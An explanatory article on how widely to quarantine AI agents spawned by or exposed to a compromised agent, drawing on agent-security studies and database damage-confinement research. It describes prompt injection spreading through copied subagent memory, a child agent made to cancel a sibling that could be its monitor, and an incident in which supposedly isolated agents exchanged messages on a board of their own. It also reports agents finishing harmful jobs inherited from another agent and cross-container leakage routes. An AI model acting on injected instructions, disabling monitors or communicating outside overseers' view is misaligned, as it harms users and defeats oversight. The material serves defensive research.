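# How widely to quarantine AI agents descended from a compromised ancestor

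## What agents inherit and what it means to quarantine them

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. It reads some material, chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and repeats until it has finished its task. The software around the model gives it memory and permission to act. Many agents can also start other agents, called subagents. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug may start one subagent to search the code and another to run the tests. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents can start their own subagents, by default down to three layers below the main conversation.

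An agent's memory is mostly text. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) lists three kinds: the current conversation, outside databases the agent searches, and files it writes in one session and reads in another. Models cannot reliably tell their operator's instructions from other instructions in this text. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this weakness by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

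An agent is compromised when an attacker's instructions, corrupted data or a harmful tendency from training steers what it does. Its operator will want to stop it, but deciding what to do about its descendants and the agents exposed to it is harder. Its descendants are the agents it spawned, the agents those spawned, and any models trained from its model. Exposed agents are those that read something it produced, whether or not they descend from it.

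### Three routes of inheritance

The most direct way for an agent to inherit a malicious instruction is by copying its parent's memory. When one agent spawns another, the child may receive all of the parent's memory, a selected part or none. Cai and colleagues show that when every spawn copies everything, a malicious instruction in the first agent's memory reaches every descendant. A child that starts from a short, fixed prompt receives the instruction only if that prompt contains it. In Claude Code, most subagents start fresh, with a task message from the parent, the project's instruction files and little else, while a "fork" copies the whole conversation so far. Starting fresh limits what a subagent inherits, but a compromised parent can still put the attacker's instruction in the task message.

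The copy is also a snapshot, so cleaning the ancestor does not clean descendants that already exist. If the operator finds the malicious text and deletes it from the parent's memory, a child spawned an hour earlier still holds the text and may go on acting on it.

The second route is through shared memory and messages, and it can connect agents that are not related by descent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how a poisoned item in one agent's private memory can enter a shared store and influence an agent that never saw the attack. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), compromise spreads between assistants through the documents their users create and share, even though the assistants belong to different users, have only private memories and send each other no messages. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar, large-scale case from July 2026, in which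 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that agents had built for themselves.

Influence by this route can also pass from child to parent. A subagent in Claude Code sends a report back to the agent that launched it, and if the subagent has read a poisoned web page, the report can include the page's instructions. Claude Code scans the reports for text that imitates its own system messages and marks what it finds, but the scan removes nothing and does not judge whether the content is malicious. Some subagents also keep a memory file whose opening lines load whenever they start, so an agent that finished last week can influence one that starts today.

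The third route is through model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds to text. If corrupted training data has given a model a harmful tendency, every agent running on that model has it, even if the agents share no memory or ancestor. Agents in the same family often share weights too. For example, user-defined subagents in Claude Code run by default on the same model as the conversation that starts them. Restarting an agent with an empty memory may address the first two routes, but it leaves the weights unchanged. Models can also descend from other models, when a developer trains a new model from an old one's saved checkpoint or on its outputs. Only experiments can show whether a harmful tendency survives that step.

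### Reading a provenance graph

To trace any of this, an operator needs a lineage record, the stored account of which agent, model or piece of data came from which. A provenance graph is a lineage record drawn as a diagram. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, describes a graph with two kinds of node: artifacts, such as a document, a message or an item in memory, and events, such as a tool call, a memory read or an act of delegation. Labeled arrows show how the nodes are related. If the arrows run from each source to whatever used it, an investigator can follow them forward from a bad item and mark everything along the way with a taint, which means that the bad item may have influenced it. Following the arrows backward from a symptom leads to possible causes.

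Zhan and colleagues count an agent as tainted only if it used a source after that source had become tainted.

The family tree and the provenance graph can differ. For example, agent A spawns B, then reads a poisoned web page, then spawns C. C saves a note in a shared folder, and D, an agent from an unrelated family, reads it. In the family tree, A is the parent of B and C, and D does not appear. In the provenance graph, the taint passes from the page to A, then to C, the note and D. It never reaches B, which got its instructions before A read the page. An operator who stops the whole family stops B unnecessarily and leaves D running, while one who follows the data stops A, C and D. The tree is still worth keeping because parents usually pass their permissions to their children. Zhan and colleagues maintain both structures, but they compute taint by following the movement of data and shared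 conversation history, not the parent-child link itself.

An arrow can show that an agent used a document without showing that the agent depended on it, a distinction Wang and colleagues draw. A log can show that the agent received the document, but finding out whether it would have acted differently without the document takes a replay with the document removed or some comparable test. Taint therefore identifies exposed agents. The adoption rate, which is the share of exposed agents that go on to act on the harmful material, has to be measured separately.

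Some arrows are also more reliable than others. The software that runs the agents records some of them, and an investigator or another model infers others afterwards. The least reliable rest on the agent's own account of what it relied on. None of the observability and provenance systems in the survey had a reported safeguard against later tampering, which is a serious gap when the suspect agent may be able to edit its own log. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators not to give agents write access to logs. Tracing makes mistakes even without tampering. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested a tracing tool on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. About 8% of the flows the tool reported were not real, and it missed about 6.5% of the real ones.

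### Two errors, and the grades of quarantine

Those mistakes lead to mistakes about which agents to stop. A false quarantine stops an agent that was not compromised, and a missed descendant is a compromised agent that keeps running. Both kinds of error are much older than AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes them in the emergency button of an escalator, which can fail because nobody presses it or because somebody presses it without cause and the sudden halt injures riders.

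Poor records make an operator more likely to commit the first error. On June 12, 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company lacked the data to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore full access until July 1.

The number of false quarantines also depends on how many agents are clean. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) reports a detection method tried on 800 agents, 70% of them infected. The method found up to 100% of the infected agents and wrongly flagged fewer than 7.1% of the clean ones. With 240 clean agents, that is at most 17 false quarantines, which is small next to the 560 infected agents. But if an operator acts early, when, say, only 8 of the 800 are infected, the same error rate could stop 56 clean agents in order to catch those 8.

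The harm from quarantining an uncompromised agent depends on how the agent is stopped. The mildest measure is a pause, in which the agent does nothing but keeps its memory and its place in the task. Removing permissions lets the agent keep working without, for example, the ability to send email or spend money. Blocking output lets the agent run but holds everything it produces until someone releases that output to other agents or the outside world. Deletion destroys the agent and its memory, so it is not strictly quarantine, which preserves the agent's state for inspection.

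These grades have no settled vocabulary. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, with separate labels for an agent that is paused, "sandboxed" (running with reduced permissions), quarantined or under review. In this draft, reports from an operator or a guardrail (a program that checks agents' behaviour) override what the agent reports about itself, since a compromised agent's self-reports are unreliable. In practice, operators combine grades. The response steps in *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, are to revoke the suspect's credentials, block its outgoing traffic, freeze its queues and take a snapshot of its working environment, with its conversation history and memory preserved for investigators.

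The most important distinction in deciding how widely to quarantine is between measures an operator can undo and those it cannot. Zhan and colleagues include both in their controls, with reversible holds on a task, its output or a queued message, and permanent revocations of permissions and credentials. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) draws a related distinction between quarantine and punishment. A quarantined agent gets no strike against its record and can return to full participation after repair. Any wide quarantine will include some clean agents, whose owners face a delay if the agents are held and released but lose the work if they are deleted. This problem arose in the detection study, where rolling infected agents back to an earlier state worked about as well as the study's own, more selective cleaning method but had a high rate of false deletions.

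Quarantining an agent, however strictly, does not retrieve what it has already passed on. Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and this applies whether the agent is deleted or only paused. Someone still has to decide how many steps beyond that agent the quarantine should extend.

### A threshold rule

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates what that decision depends on. The calculation comes from none of the works named above.

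Suppose a compromised agent passes the compromise to each of its children with probability q. A descendant d steps away is then compromised with probability q^d, because every one of the d handovers has to succeed. Let C be the cost of isolating a clean agent, and H the harm avoided by isolating a compromised one. For an agent whose probability of being compromised is p, isolation has an expected benefit of pH and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The benefit is the larger of the two when p exceeds C/(C + H). The rule is therefore to isolate a descendant when

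q^d > C/(C + H).

In this example, q = 0.5, each agent has three children, and a missed compromise is nine times as bad as a false quarantine, so H = 9C. The threshold is 1/10.

| Generation | Agents | Chance that each is compromised | Expected compromised | Expected clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 25% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 27 | 12.5% | 3.4 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 81 | 6.3% | 5.1 | 75.9 |
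| 5 | 243 | 3.1% | 7.6 | 235.4 |
| 6 | 729 | 1.6% | 11.4 | 717.6 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 0.8% | 17.1 | 2,169.9 |

The third generation, at 12.5%, is above the threshold and the fourth is below it. The operator therefore isolates 39 descendants, about 7 of them compromised and 32 clean, and leaves about 5 compromised agents among the 81 in the fourth generation. With H = 99C, the threshold drops to 1/100 and the operator quarantines through the sixth generation. That means isolating 1,092 agents, of which about 31 are compromised, or about 34 clean agents for each compromised one.

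The fourth column grows while the third shrinks. Each compromised agent has on average 1.5 compromised children (three times 0.5), so the first generation outside the quarantine always has more compromised agents than any generation inside it, though they are harder to find among the clean ones. If the average were below one, the compromise would die out by itself.

Less disruptive isolation widens the quarantine about as much as graver harm does. If H = 9C for a full stop, switching to a reversible hold that is a tenth as disruptive and prevents the same harm lowers the threshold to 1/91, and the rule again reaches the sixth generation. A test that clears clean agents quickly would have the same effect, because it shortens the hold.

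The rule treats H as the same for every agent and ignores further spread. But a compromised agent left running in the fourth generation can spawn others, and its H should include the harm they do. Omitting that harm makes the rule stop too early.

It also judges each agent separately, although infection within a family is correlated because all the paths below a child run through that child. In the example, each first-generation child has 12 descendants in the next two generations. If a test shows that the child is clean, all 12 are clean too, unless infection reached them by another route. If the child is compromised, the 12 descendants' probabilities of being compromised double. An operator who examines the three children first could release a large part of the 39 or learn that the quarantine needs to go a generation deeper. For a harmful tendency in the weights, the correlation is close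 to total, and counting generations of spawned agents is not useful.

Nobody knows q at the start of an incident. With H = 9C, a q of 0.3 means isolating only the three children, while a q of 0.8 means isolating ten generations of descendants. *Mind Viruses* (2026) gives some support for treating q as a constant, because infection rates along its chains of agents stayed mostly level after a small early drop. But in the same experiments, the harmful text spread far less when an agent saved it in a file that did not load automatically at the next start.

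Finally, the rule does not account for missing records. It requires d, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators cannot always see the agents that their agents spawn or the delegation chains between them. An exposed agent outside the family has no d in the tree, though an operator with a provenance graph could count steps along its arrows instead. Where the graph has gaps, someone must choose a default. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that checks the origin of inputs to an agent's tool calls, treats any source it cannot find in the record as hostile. If quarantine used the same default, each gap in the log would mean fewer missed descendants but more false quarantines.

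## Subagents created by a compromised OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent accessible through chat services such as Discord. It became one of the most starred projects on GitHub within months of its release, and later projects have borrowed its design. Cai and colleagues made it the main subject of *When Child Inherits* (May 2026). They assume an attacker already controls an agent and examine which of its child agents the attacker also gains control of.

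Whether to quarantine a subagent along with its parent depends on the kind of subagent. A session-based subagent holds a continuing conversation and remembers earlier turns. A task-oriented subagent starts from a prepared prompt, does one job and returns the result. In the version of OpenClaw that Cai and colleagues tested, session-based subagents got all of their parent's memory, including the chat history and tool settings, regardless of what their job required.

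The researchers demonstrated this with a harmless rule. They told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained a certain keyword. They then had it spawn a child agent to tell jokes about history, and changed the file's contents. When they sent the child the keyword, it read out the new contents, although nobody had told it about the file or the rule.

When each new subagent receives a full copy of its parent's memory, one injection in the root agent can reach every descendant spawned afterward. Any malicious text in the parent's memory at the time of the spawn is copied to the child, and then to the child's own children in the same way. The demonstration covered one parent and one child, so the claim about whole trees is a deduction from how the copying works. Cai and colleagues call this spread through the whole tree a worst case.

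Changing the model did not prevent the attacks. Models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI all reproduced the core behavior. The paper attributes the weakness to how the framework handles sessions and memory. It gives no success rates, however, so it is unclear how often a child agent that holds malicious text follows the instructions in it.

### How many children receive the copy

Agent Zero and Hermes, two other open-source frameworks that Cai and colleagues examined, spawn only task-oriented children, so an injection reaches a child only if the parent includes it in the child's prompt. This offers some protection, but the software does not enforce it, and in an incident the compromised agent is the one choosing what goes in the prompt.

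OpenClaw's documentation describes a narrower default than the paper does. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, an ordinary child starts with a clean transcript unless the parent asks for a copy, while a child tied to a chat thread gets a copy by default. The documentation shipped with release 2026.5.7 already described children as starting clean unless the parent asked otherwise. The two accounts may be compatible, because Cai and colleagues tested version 3.13 and ran their agents on a Discord server, where session-based children could well have been tied to threads.

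For each spawn, OpenClaw reports whether the child got a copy of the parent's conversation or a clean start, so an operator does not have to work this out during an incident. The report is correct even when the parent asked for a copy but OpenClaw gave the child a clean start because the history was too long. An operator who keeps these reports has a lineage record showing which children received the parent's conversation.

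Every subagent, even one given a clean start, loads AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions in the agent's workspace. If a compromised parent has altered that file, subagents that load it later get the altered version in either mode. Subagents also share login credentials. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explains that these are always available to a subagent as a fallback and that no setting turns this off.

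The same page gives default limits of five active children per session and five levels of descent, so one main agent can have at most 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 ordinary subagents alive at once. If each gets a full copy of its parent's memory, an injection at the root before the tree grows exposes all of them. If only half of all spawns (an invented figure) pass on the part of the memory that contains the injection, each exposed agent has 2.5 exposed children on average, and the expected number of exposed descendants is 2.5 + 2.5² + 2.5³ + 2.5⁴ + 2.5⁵, or about 161. If one spawn in five passes it on, the expected number is 5. Passing on less memory lowers the total quickly because the reduction applies again at every generation.

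Cai and colleagues propose building such a cut into the software. Their framework would divide the parent's memory into labeled segments and give each child only the segments its role entitles it to see. The joke-teller would not have received the file-reading rule. The scheme depends on labeling segments accurately when they are written, a problem Cai and colleagues leave to future work. It would also not stop children from inheriting malicious text in a segment open to every role.

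Their other proposal could make some quarantines unnecessary. Parent and children would share a log in which the parent can revoke an item of memory, and each child would check the log before acting on that item. Revoking the malicious text would disable it in every running child without stopping any of them. But the parent controls the log, which is a problem when the parent is the compromised agent. Revocation also doesn't undo anything a child wrote or changed while acting on the text.

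### What stopping a parent stops

When an operator explicitly stops a parent's run, OpenClaw also cancels that run's children and all their descendants, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. Because this cascade selects agents by descent, it stops clean children and misses exposed agents in other trees. It also leaves the stopped run's ancestors running. A compromised grandchild exposes the agents above it because subagents report their results to their direct parent, which combines them before reporting to its own parent.

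The cascade is closer to cancellation than to quarantine. Finished results stay available for inspection, and the operator can reopen a retained child with its conversation intact. But OpenClaw does not replay a command that the stop interrupted, so a clean child loses whatever work it was in the middle of.

Stopping a compromised agent does not always stop the work it started. An abort command that does not name a particular run stops the parent but not its children, and commands that an agent deliberately started as independent background jobs keep running. Children also continue when their parent finishes normally or times out, so they may still be working long after the compromised ancestor has ended. Restarting OpenClaw's server is no substitute for stopping them explicitly, because unfinished children can resume afterwards in their old sessions, with whatever those sessions contained.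 An explicit stop is final. OpenClaw treats an incomplete cancellation as an error, and its chat command for stopping a tree reports how many children stopped and how many did not, so the operator at least knows when some remain.

An attacker could use the power to stop agents. In another test, Cai and colleagues told one child in ordinary language to terminate a sibling, and it did, although only the parent or the root agent should have had that authority. A compromised child could do the same to a sibling assigned to monitor it. OpenClaw now describes cancellation as confined to an agent's own tree. That protects siblings, but a compromised parent could still cancel its clean children. An operator therefore needs a way to stop agents that does not depend on any agent in the tree.

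### How often exposed agents act on what they inherit

All of this concerns exposure, but many exposed agents might ignore what they inherit. If so, stopping every one of them would be mostly false quarantine. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured the adoption rate directly. Its benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, was published in September by Zhuque Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent. It consists of 20 office and technical jobs, such as responding to a security incident or handling a refund. In each job the agent has four tools. Two inspect the situation, one would do harm, and one resolves the matter safely. A log outside the agent's control records harm only if the agent under test takes the harmful action itself.

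The researchers gave each model every job in three forms. The normal form was a legitimate task, and the direct form was a harmful request. The inherited form was the record of an earlier agent that had received the same harmful request, inspected the situation and was about to take the harmful action, together with a single instruction to continue. The researchers produced these records with a modified Qwen model whose refusals were weak.

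| Model tested | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after an inherited record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |

The difference between the last two columns matters most for quarantine. The glm-5.3-flash-ioa model did harm on 2 of 20 direct requests but 8 of 20 inherited records. A model that usually refuses a harmful request may still finish the same job if it finds it half done. A good record of refusals is therefore a poor reason to leave its exposed agents running, and good behavior on normal tasks is an even poorer one.

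The samples are small, with one run per job and condition. Eight harmful runs out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 61%, and Wu and colleagues note that even zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%. Still, the lowest adoption rate in the table is well above the one-in-ten threshold in the earlier worked example.

These rates also change how the threshold rule applies to copied memory. Under full copying, the software copies the malicious text automatically, so a child that ignores it still passes it on to its own children. A fifth-generation descendant is then about as likely to act on the text as a first-generation one, whereas the rule assumed that the chance of compromise shrinks with each generation because every handover has to succeed. At an adoption rate of 40% and a threshold of 10%, the operator would isolate every descendant that received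 the copy, however distant. A child's refusal also becomes part of the copied conversation and might make its own children more careful, but RogueHandoff-20 did not test this.

Cutting the records short reduced harm. Wu and colleagues gave two of the models only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each record. The rate of harmful runs for glm-5.3-flash-ioa fell from 40% to 5%, 20% and 5%, respectively. All six of these harmful runs came from records cut just after a complete tool call, rather than in the middle of text or reasoning. For deepseek-v4-flash, the rate fell from 85% to zero at all three lengths.

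The deepseek-v4-flash zeros under partial inheritance reflect unfinished jobs rather than resistance. The model timed out in 22 of those 60 runs and left the job unresolved in the other 38, so it never completed the job safely. A child that receives a fragment of its parent's memory may be harmless mainly because it cannot work out what to do.

### Whether the spread sustains itself

RogueHandoff-20 does not show a self-sustaining cascade. Each test covers a single handover of a record that the researchers had prepared, and it measures whether the recipient does harm, which is different from whether the recipient passes the material on. Wu and colleagues set out what a cascade would take in a formula borrowed from epidemiology:

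R₀ = d × q.

Here q is the chance that an agent adopts the harmful material it receives, and d is the average number of agents to which a compromised agent passes that material before it recovers or somebody stops it. The compromise can keep growing if R₀ is above 1. If R₀ is below 1, it dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R₀) agents, including the first. If the benchmark's rates carried over to real deployments, growth would require more than 2.5 recipients per compromised agent at a q of 0.4, and just over one at a q of 0.95. Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R₀ from the benchmark this way, because nobody has measured d, and q may be quite different when real agents exchange messages. In the formula, quarantine lowers d by stopping a compromised agent sooner, even if every agent it reaches is as susceptible as before.

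Self-spreading prompts are an older idea. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied text that replicates as agents communicate. In *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a doctored image placed in one agent's memory spread through a simulated population as agents interacted in pairs. Unlike the material in those attacks, the records in RogueHandoff-20 are not designed to replicate, so they test the more ordinary danger that agents tend to continue work that another agent has started.

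### Contacts that no family tree records

For the compromise to spread, agents also need a way to reach each other. Wu and colleagues searched 14 public deployments for routes between agents that were supposed to have none. Most of the deployments were systems that test agents on many tasks in parallel. Such systems typically run each task in its own container, a software environment meant to be separate from the others.

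In mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, two containers with default settings joined the same network. The researchers started a small service in one container and used it to pass three freshly generated markers to the other, although the two shared no folder. Disconnecting the receiving container from the network blocked the transfer, but the container could still run its own commands. Harbor, a testing framework, gives each run a separate network by default, and the same kind of attempt failed there.

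Separate runs could affect each other through shared files and accounts as well as through networks. In the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, separate attempts at the same task shared a workspace, and one attempt could overwrite another's files. In one setup for WebArena, which tests agents on websites, separate browser sessions use the same underlying applications and accounts, so one run could leave text for a later run to find. Wu and colleagues inferred this WebArena risk from the source code and did not test it.

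A family tree would show none of these contacts, and a provenance graph would include them only if somebody had logged the network, the workspace or the shared account. The transfer between containers shows that data can cross, but it used no models and the researchers supplied the address, so it does not show whether agents would find the address themselves. In the July 2026 incident, agents did converge on a common message board, but Wu and colleagues could not establish how they first found it.

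If an operator discovers such a route during an incident, treating every container on the network as exposed could stop hundreds of agents that never exchanged anything, while ignoring the route could leave compromised ones running. Logs of actual transfers would help the operator narrow down which containers were exposed. Without them, cutting the network between containers is a sensible first step, because it prevents new exposure and lets agents that do not need the network keep working while someone examines them.

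### Checks between four agents

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, followed contamination beyond a single handover, through a chain of four agents (a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator). All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, each with its own prompt and working memory. Wang planted false facts, preferences or other instructions in the planner only, and a second model judged whether each agent's output reflected them. Contamination in this study is milder than harm in RogueHandoff-20, since an agent counts as contaminated if it recommends one programming language because of a planted preference.

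In 100 runs without checks, the planner's output was contaminated in 40, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and the validator's in 75. The rate rose along the chain, whereas under the threshold rule it should have fallen. So in at least 35 runs, the validator's output was contaminated even though the planner's had looked clean. An agent can evidently pass on material without showing any effect of it. This weakens the shortcut of examining the first generation and releasing the descendants of every child that passes, because the examination has to show that the child does not hold the material, and clean output is not enough to show this.

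Wang then repeated the 100 runs with a check at every boundary between agents. The check compared what an agent passed on with reference outputs made before the contamination, and it kept the final output clean in all 100 runs. Another 100 runs used an anomaly detector that adjusts its own thresholds, and the final output was contaminated in 4. Under each method, 60 of the 100 runs still had at least one contaminated agent, but contamination never reached all four agents, as it had in 39 of the 100 runs without checks.

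Wang acknowledges that the perfect score is an upper bound, because it needs known-good outputs for comparison. An operator who had those for every step would have little need for the agents. A more realistic method is to have the output checked by a fresh instance of the model that has not seen the contaminated conversation. In a separate test on eight models, this reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. Asking the exposed agent to check itself was less dependable. It made no difference on GPT-4o-mini. On Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, contamination rose from 70% to 80%, but each condition had only 20 runs, so the difference is two runs.

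The timing of checks also matters. Wang followed three models over 20 turns of conversation, with four types of planted material and five runs for each combination of model and type. In three of the twelve combinations, no run showed contamination at the start, but all five did by turn 20. An operator who checked those agents right after exposure would have released all of them. Planted preferences were the most persistent type, present at both the first and twentieth turns in every run on all three models.

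If boundary checks worked as well in practice as in the four-agent chain, they could replace much of the quarantine downstream of a compromised agent. The downstream agents could keep running while the checks blocked only contaminated output. But wrongly blocking good output does much the same harm as a false quarantine, and Wang gives no figures for how much legitimate work got through.

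## A database after a malicious transaction

An operator tracing a compromised agent usually has to estimate how far the damage spread. A database can often calculate the spread from its records, and by the late 1990s researchers were designing quarantines that relied on this calculation.

A database groups its work into transactions, which are sets of reads and writes that it carries out completely or not at all, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. When a transaction finishes, it "commits", and the database treats its results as permanent. *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (Ammann, Jajodia and Liu, 2002) studies what to do when a committed transaction turns out to be malicious, perhaps because a dishonest employee submitted it. By then, honest transactions may have read the false values and written new ones based on them, and further transactions may have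 read those.

Detection is slow compared with the spread of damage. Liu, Jing and colleagues describe a prototype called ITDB in *The Design and Implementation of a Self-Healing Database System*. They note that a commercial database of the time could run over 1,000 transactions a second, while detectors of unusual behavior typically needed seconds or minutes to identify an attack. At that speed, about 60,000 transactions follow an attack that goes unnoticed for one minute. The traditional remedy is to restore the database to a moment before the attack, which discards all the legitimate work done since.

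### Computing the affected set

The more selective method tracks which transactions read data that others wrote. One transaction depends on another if it reads an item that the other wrote and that no other transaction has overwritten in between. A transaction is affected if a chain of such dependencies leads back to the malicious one. Every item that an affected transaction writes counts as damaged until someone repairs it.

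*Multi-Phase Damage Confinement in Database Systems for Intrusion Tolerance* (Liu and Jajodia, 2001) gives an example with a malicious transaction, B1, and four honest ones. Each transaction reads its items and then rewrites them.

| Transaction, in order of commitment | Items read and rewritten | Affected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | x, u | Malicious | |
| G3 | z | No | z was still clean |
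| G1 | x, y | Yes | Read x after B1 wrote it |
| G2 | y, v | Yes | Read y after G1 wrote it |
| G4 | u, y, z | Yes | Read u after B1 wrote it, and y after G2 did |

All five items end up damaged, but G3's work is worth keeping. The database repairs z by restoring the value G3 wrote, which a full restore would have discarded.

This method needs a record of reads, but ordinary databases log only writes. ITDB reconstructs the reads from the text of each command, using a template prepared in advance for each type of transaction. For example, the template for a deposit shows that it reads one balance from the table of accounts, and the command contains the account number. The reconstruction may be only approximate for complicated commands, so Liu and Jajodia require templates to err toward inclusion and cover everything a transaction really reads or writes. This causes some unnecessary confinement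 when a template includes extra items, but a missing item could let damage escape.

Even a perfect record of reads misses damage that spreads through deletions. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking and Repairing Damaged Databases Using Before Image Table*, point out that later transactions can go wrong because they lack data that an attacker deleted. Suppose an attacker removes a customer from a list of frozen accounts. A later payment check finds no entry for the customer and approves a transfer. The check has read no corrupted item, so tracing reads would not flag it. An agent could look clean in a provenance graph for the same reason if an attacker had deleted a warning from its memory.

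### Confining first and releasing later

One-phase confinement contains the damage by blocking each item once the investigation shows that it is damaged. This avoids blocking clean items, but new transactions keep reading damaged items that the investigation has not reached yet, which spreads the damage. The investigation then has more to examine and takes longer, so the damage has more time to spread.

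A calculation with invented numbers shows how damage can spread faster than the database repairs it. Suppose the database finds and repairs 20 damaged items a minute, while each damaged item still in use damages another every two minutes on average. If 30 items are damaged at the start, new damage initially appears at 15 items a minute, and the database finishes in just under three minutes, after about 55 repairs. If 50 are damaged, new damage initially appears at 25 items a minute, and repair never catches up. The threshold is 40 items. Above it, the database can still recover if it slows down new transactions, as Liu and colleagues propose.

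In Liu and Jajodia's multiphase confinement, the database first blocks everything that might be damaged, then releases items as it confirms they are clean.

The initial block relies on timestamps. As soon as the detector reports a malicious transaction, the database denies access to everything that transaction wrote and everything written since it committed. It also cancels unfinished transactions that have already read a blocked item, because they could spread the damage. Older data is safe, since damage spreads only through later writes. Checking a timestamp takes almost no time, so the block can take effect before any new transaction runs.

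Much of the blocked data is clean. To release it, the database runs three tests that differ in speed and precision:

- **By type of transaction.** Before any attack, the database works out which types can affect which others. In TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates a wholesale supplier, a malicious "delivery" transaction cannot affect any "new order" transaction. The database can quickly release the categories of data that only unaffected types have written.
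- **By the particular records involved.** In a simpler banking benchmark, all transactions belong to one type, so the type test releases nothing. But each transaction names an account, a teller and a branch. If two transactions share none of these, neither can have affected the other directly.
- **By the full log.** The database goes through the recorded reads and writes in order and computes the affected set exactly. This is the slowest test, but it eventually releases every item that the initial block held by mistake.

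Damaged items become available again once the database has repaired them.

The type test also improves if the database keeps track of which transactions have run. Suppose transactions of type A can affect type C only through type B. If the malicious transaction was of type A and no B has run since, every C is still clean. The final version of the scheme uses this to release more data early.

In the example above, the simplest version of the log test would have let the database release z after finding G3 clean, even though G4 had damaged z after G3 wrote to it. In the corrected version, the database also checks that no other transaction has written to the item since the clean one did. The same precaution applies to a folder that several agents share. If another agent has edited a note since it was written, clearing the original writer is not enough to clear the note.

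Liu and Jajodia prove that, with this correction and with templates that leave nothing out, no damage spreads after the initial block. This makes the investigation much simpler, because the stretch of history to examine is fixed. The proof covers only damage from attacks the detector has reported.

A second malicious transaction may be discovered while the database is still repairing damage from the first. *DDCS*, a later prototype by Liu and Wang, extends the scheme to this case. If the newly discovered transaction committed before the known one, the system withdraws every release, moves the start of the blocked period back and repeats the tests. If it committed later, the system has to reconsider only data written after that commit. An agent operator who traces a compromise to an earlier source than first thought would likewise have to recheck agents already released.

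### The cost of each approach

Multiphase confinement temporarily blocks clean data, while one-phase confinement takes more computing to keep up with damage that is still spreading. Liu and Jajodia leave the choice to the security officer who knows the application. Liu and colleagues judge that multiphase confinement may not be worthwhile when damage spreads little during the investigation, and they designed ITDB to switch between the two. In one of their sample rules, ITDB slows new transactions by 20% and switches from one-phase to multiphase confinement when the share of undamaged data falls to 80% and more than three new transactions arrive per second.

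None of these prototypes ran both approaches on the same workload, so the measurements do not establish which has lower overhead. They are more informative about the overhead of keeping the necessary records. Liu and Jajodia found in preliminary tests that intercepting transactions lengthened response times by 10% to 30%, not counting the overhead of enforcing confinement. In ITDB's tests, which used only one-phase confinement, response times rose by 11% to 20% for small transactions and by 37% to 68% for large ones. Liu and Wang call the performance overhead of DDCS reasonable but give no figures.

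A later system, *TRACE* (Bai, Yu and Liu, 2008), recorded dependencies with less overhead. It modified PostgreSQL, an open-source database, to mark each record with the transaction that last changed it. This added 0.58 milliseconds to an average transaction of 7.1 milliseconds, or about 8%. After an attack, TRACE blocks every record changed since the malicious transaction and releases each one once it finds it undamaged or repairs it. It also keeps earlier versions of records so that read-only queries do not have to wait.

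In five-minute tests, TRACE handled about 150,000 transactions. When 10% of them were malicious or affected, it saved about 10,000 legitimate transactions that restoring the database to an earlier moment would have undone. Throughput fell by about 20%. In a run with 25% malicious or affected, throughput dropped by almost 40% at worst and recovered to 20% below normal within three seconds, whereas the unmodified database stopped service. The advantage over a full restore shrank under heavier attack. In some conditions, TRACE reduced the average delay by only about 15%.

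The savings depend on discovering the attack while the records still exist. TRACE deletes old entries to keep its dependency table small, and in the experiments it kept them for 300 seconds. That was ample because Bai and colleagues assumed that detection took three seconds on average. An operator would need to keep lineage records for much longer to handle an agent compromise discovered weeks later.

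Wang and Liu (2006), in *Modeling and Evaluating the Survivability of an Intrusion Tolerant Database System*, tried to measure the harm to clean data directly. They defined "integrity" as the share of time in which all accessible data is clean, and "rewarding-availability" as the share in which all clean data is accessible. Confining clean data lowers rewarding-availability, but the measure does not isolate false quarantine because its formula also counts the time before an attack is detected as a loss.

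Wang and Liu applied these measures to a mathematical model of ITDB, which they had checked against a running system. Under light attack, even a false alarm rate near 100% left integrity above 0.85 and rewarding-availability above 0.6. With no automatic detection, both were about 0.5. This suggests that missed attacks did more harm than false alarms, but the result depends on how long missed attacks last, and they set manual detection to be 750 times slower than automatic.

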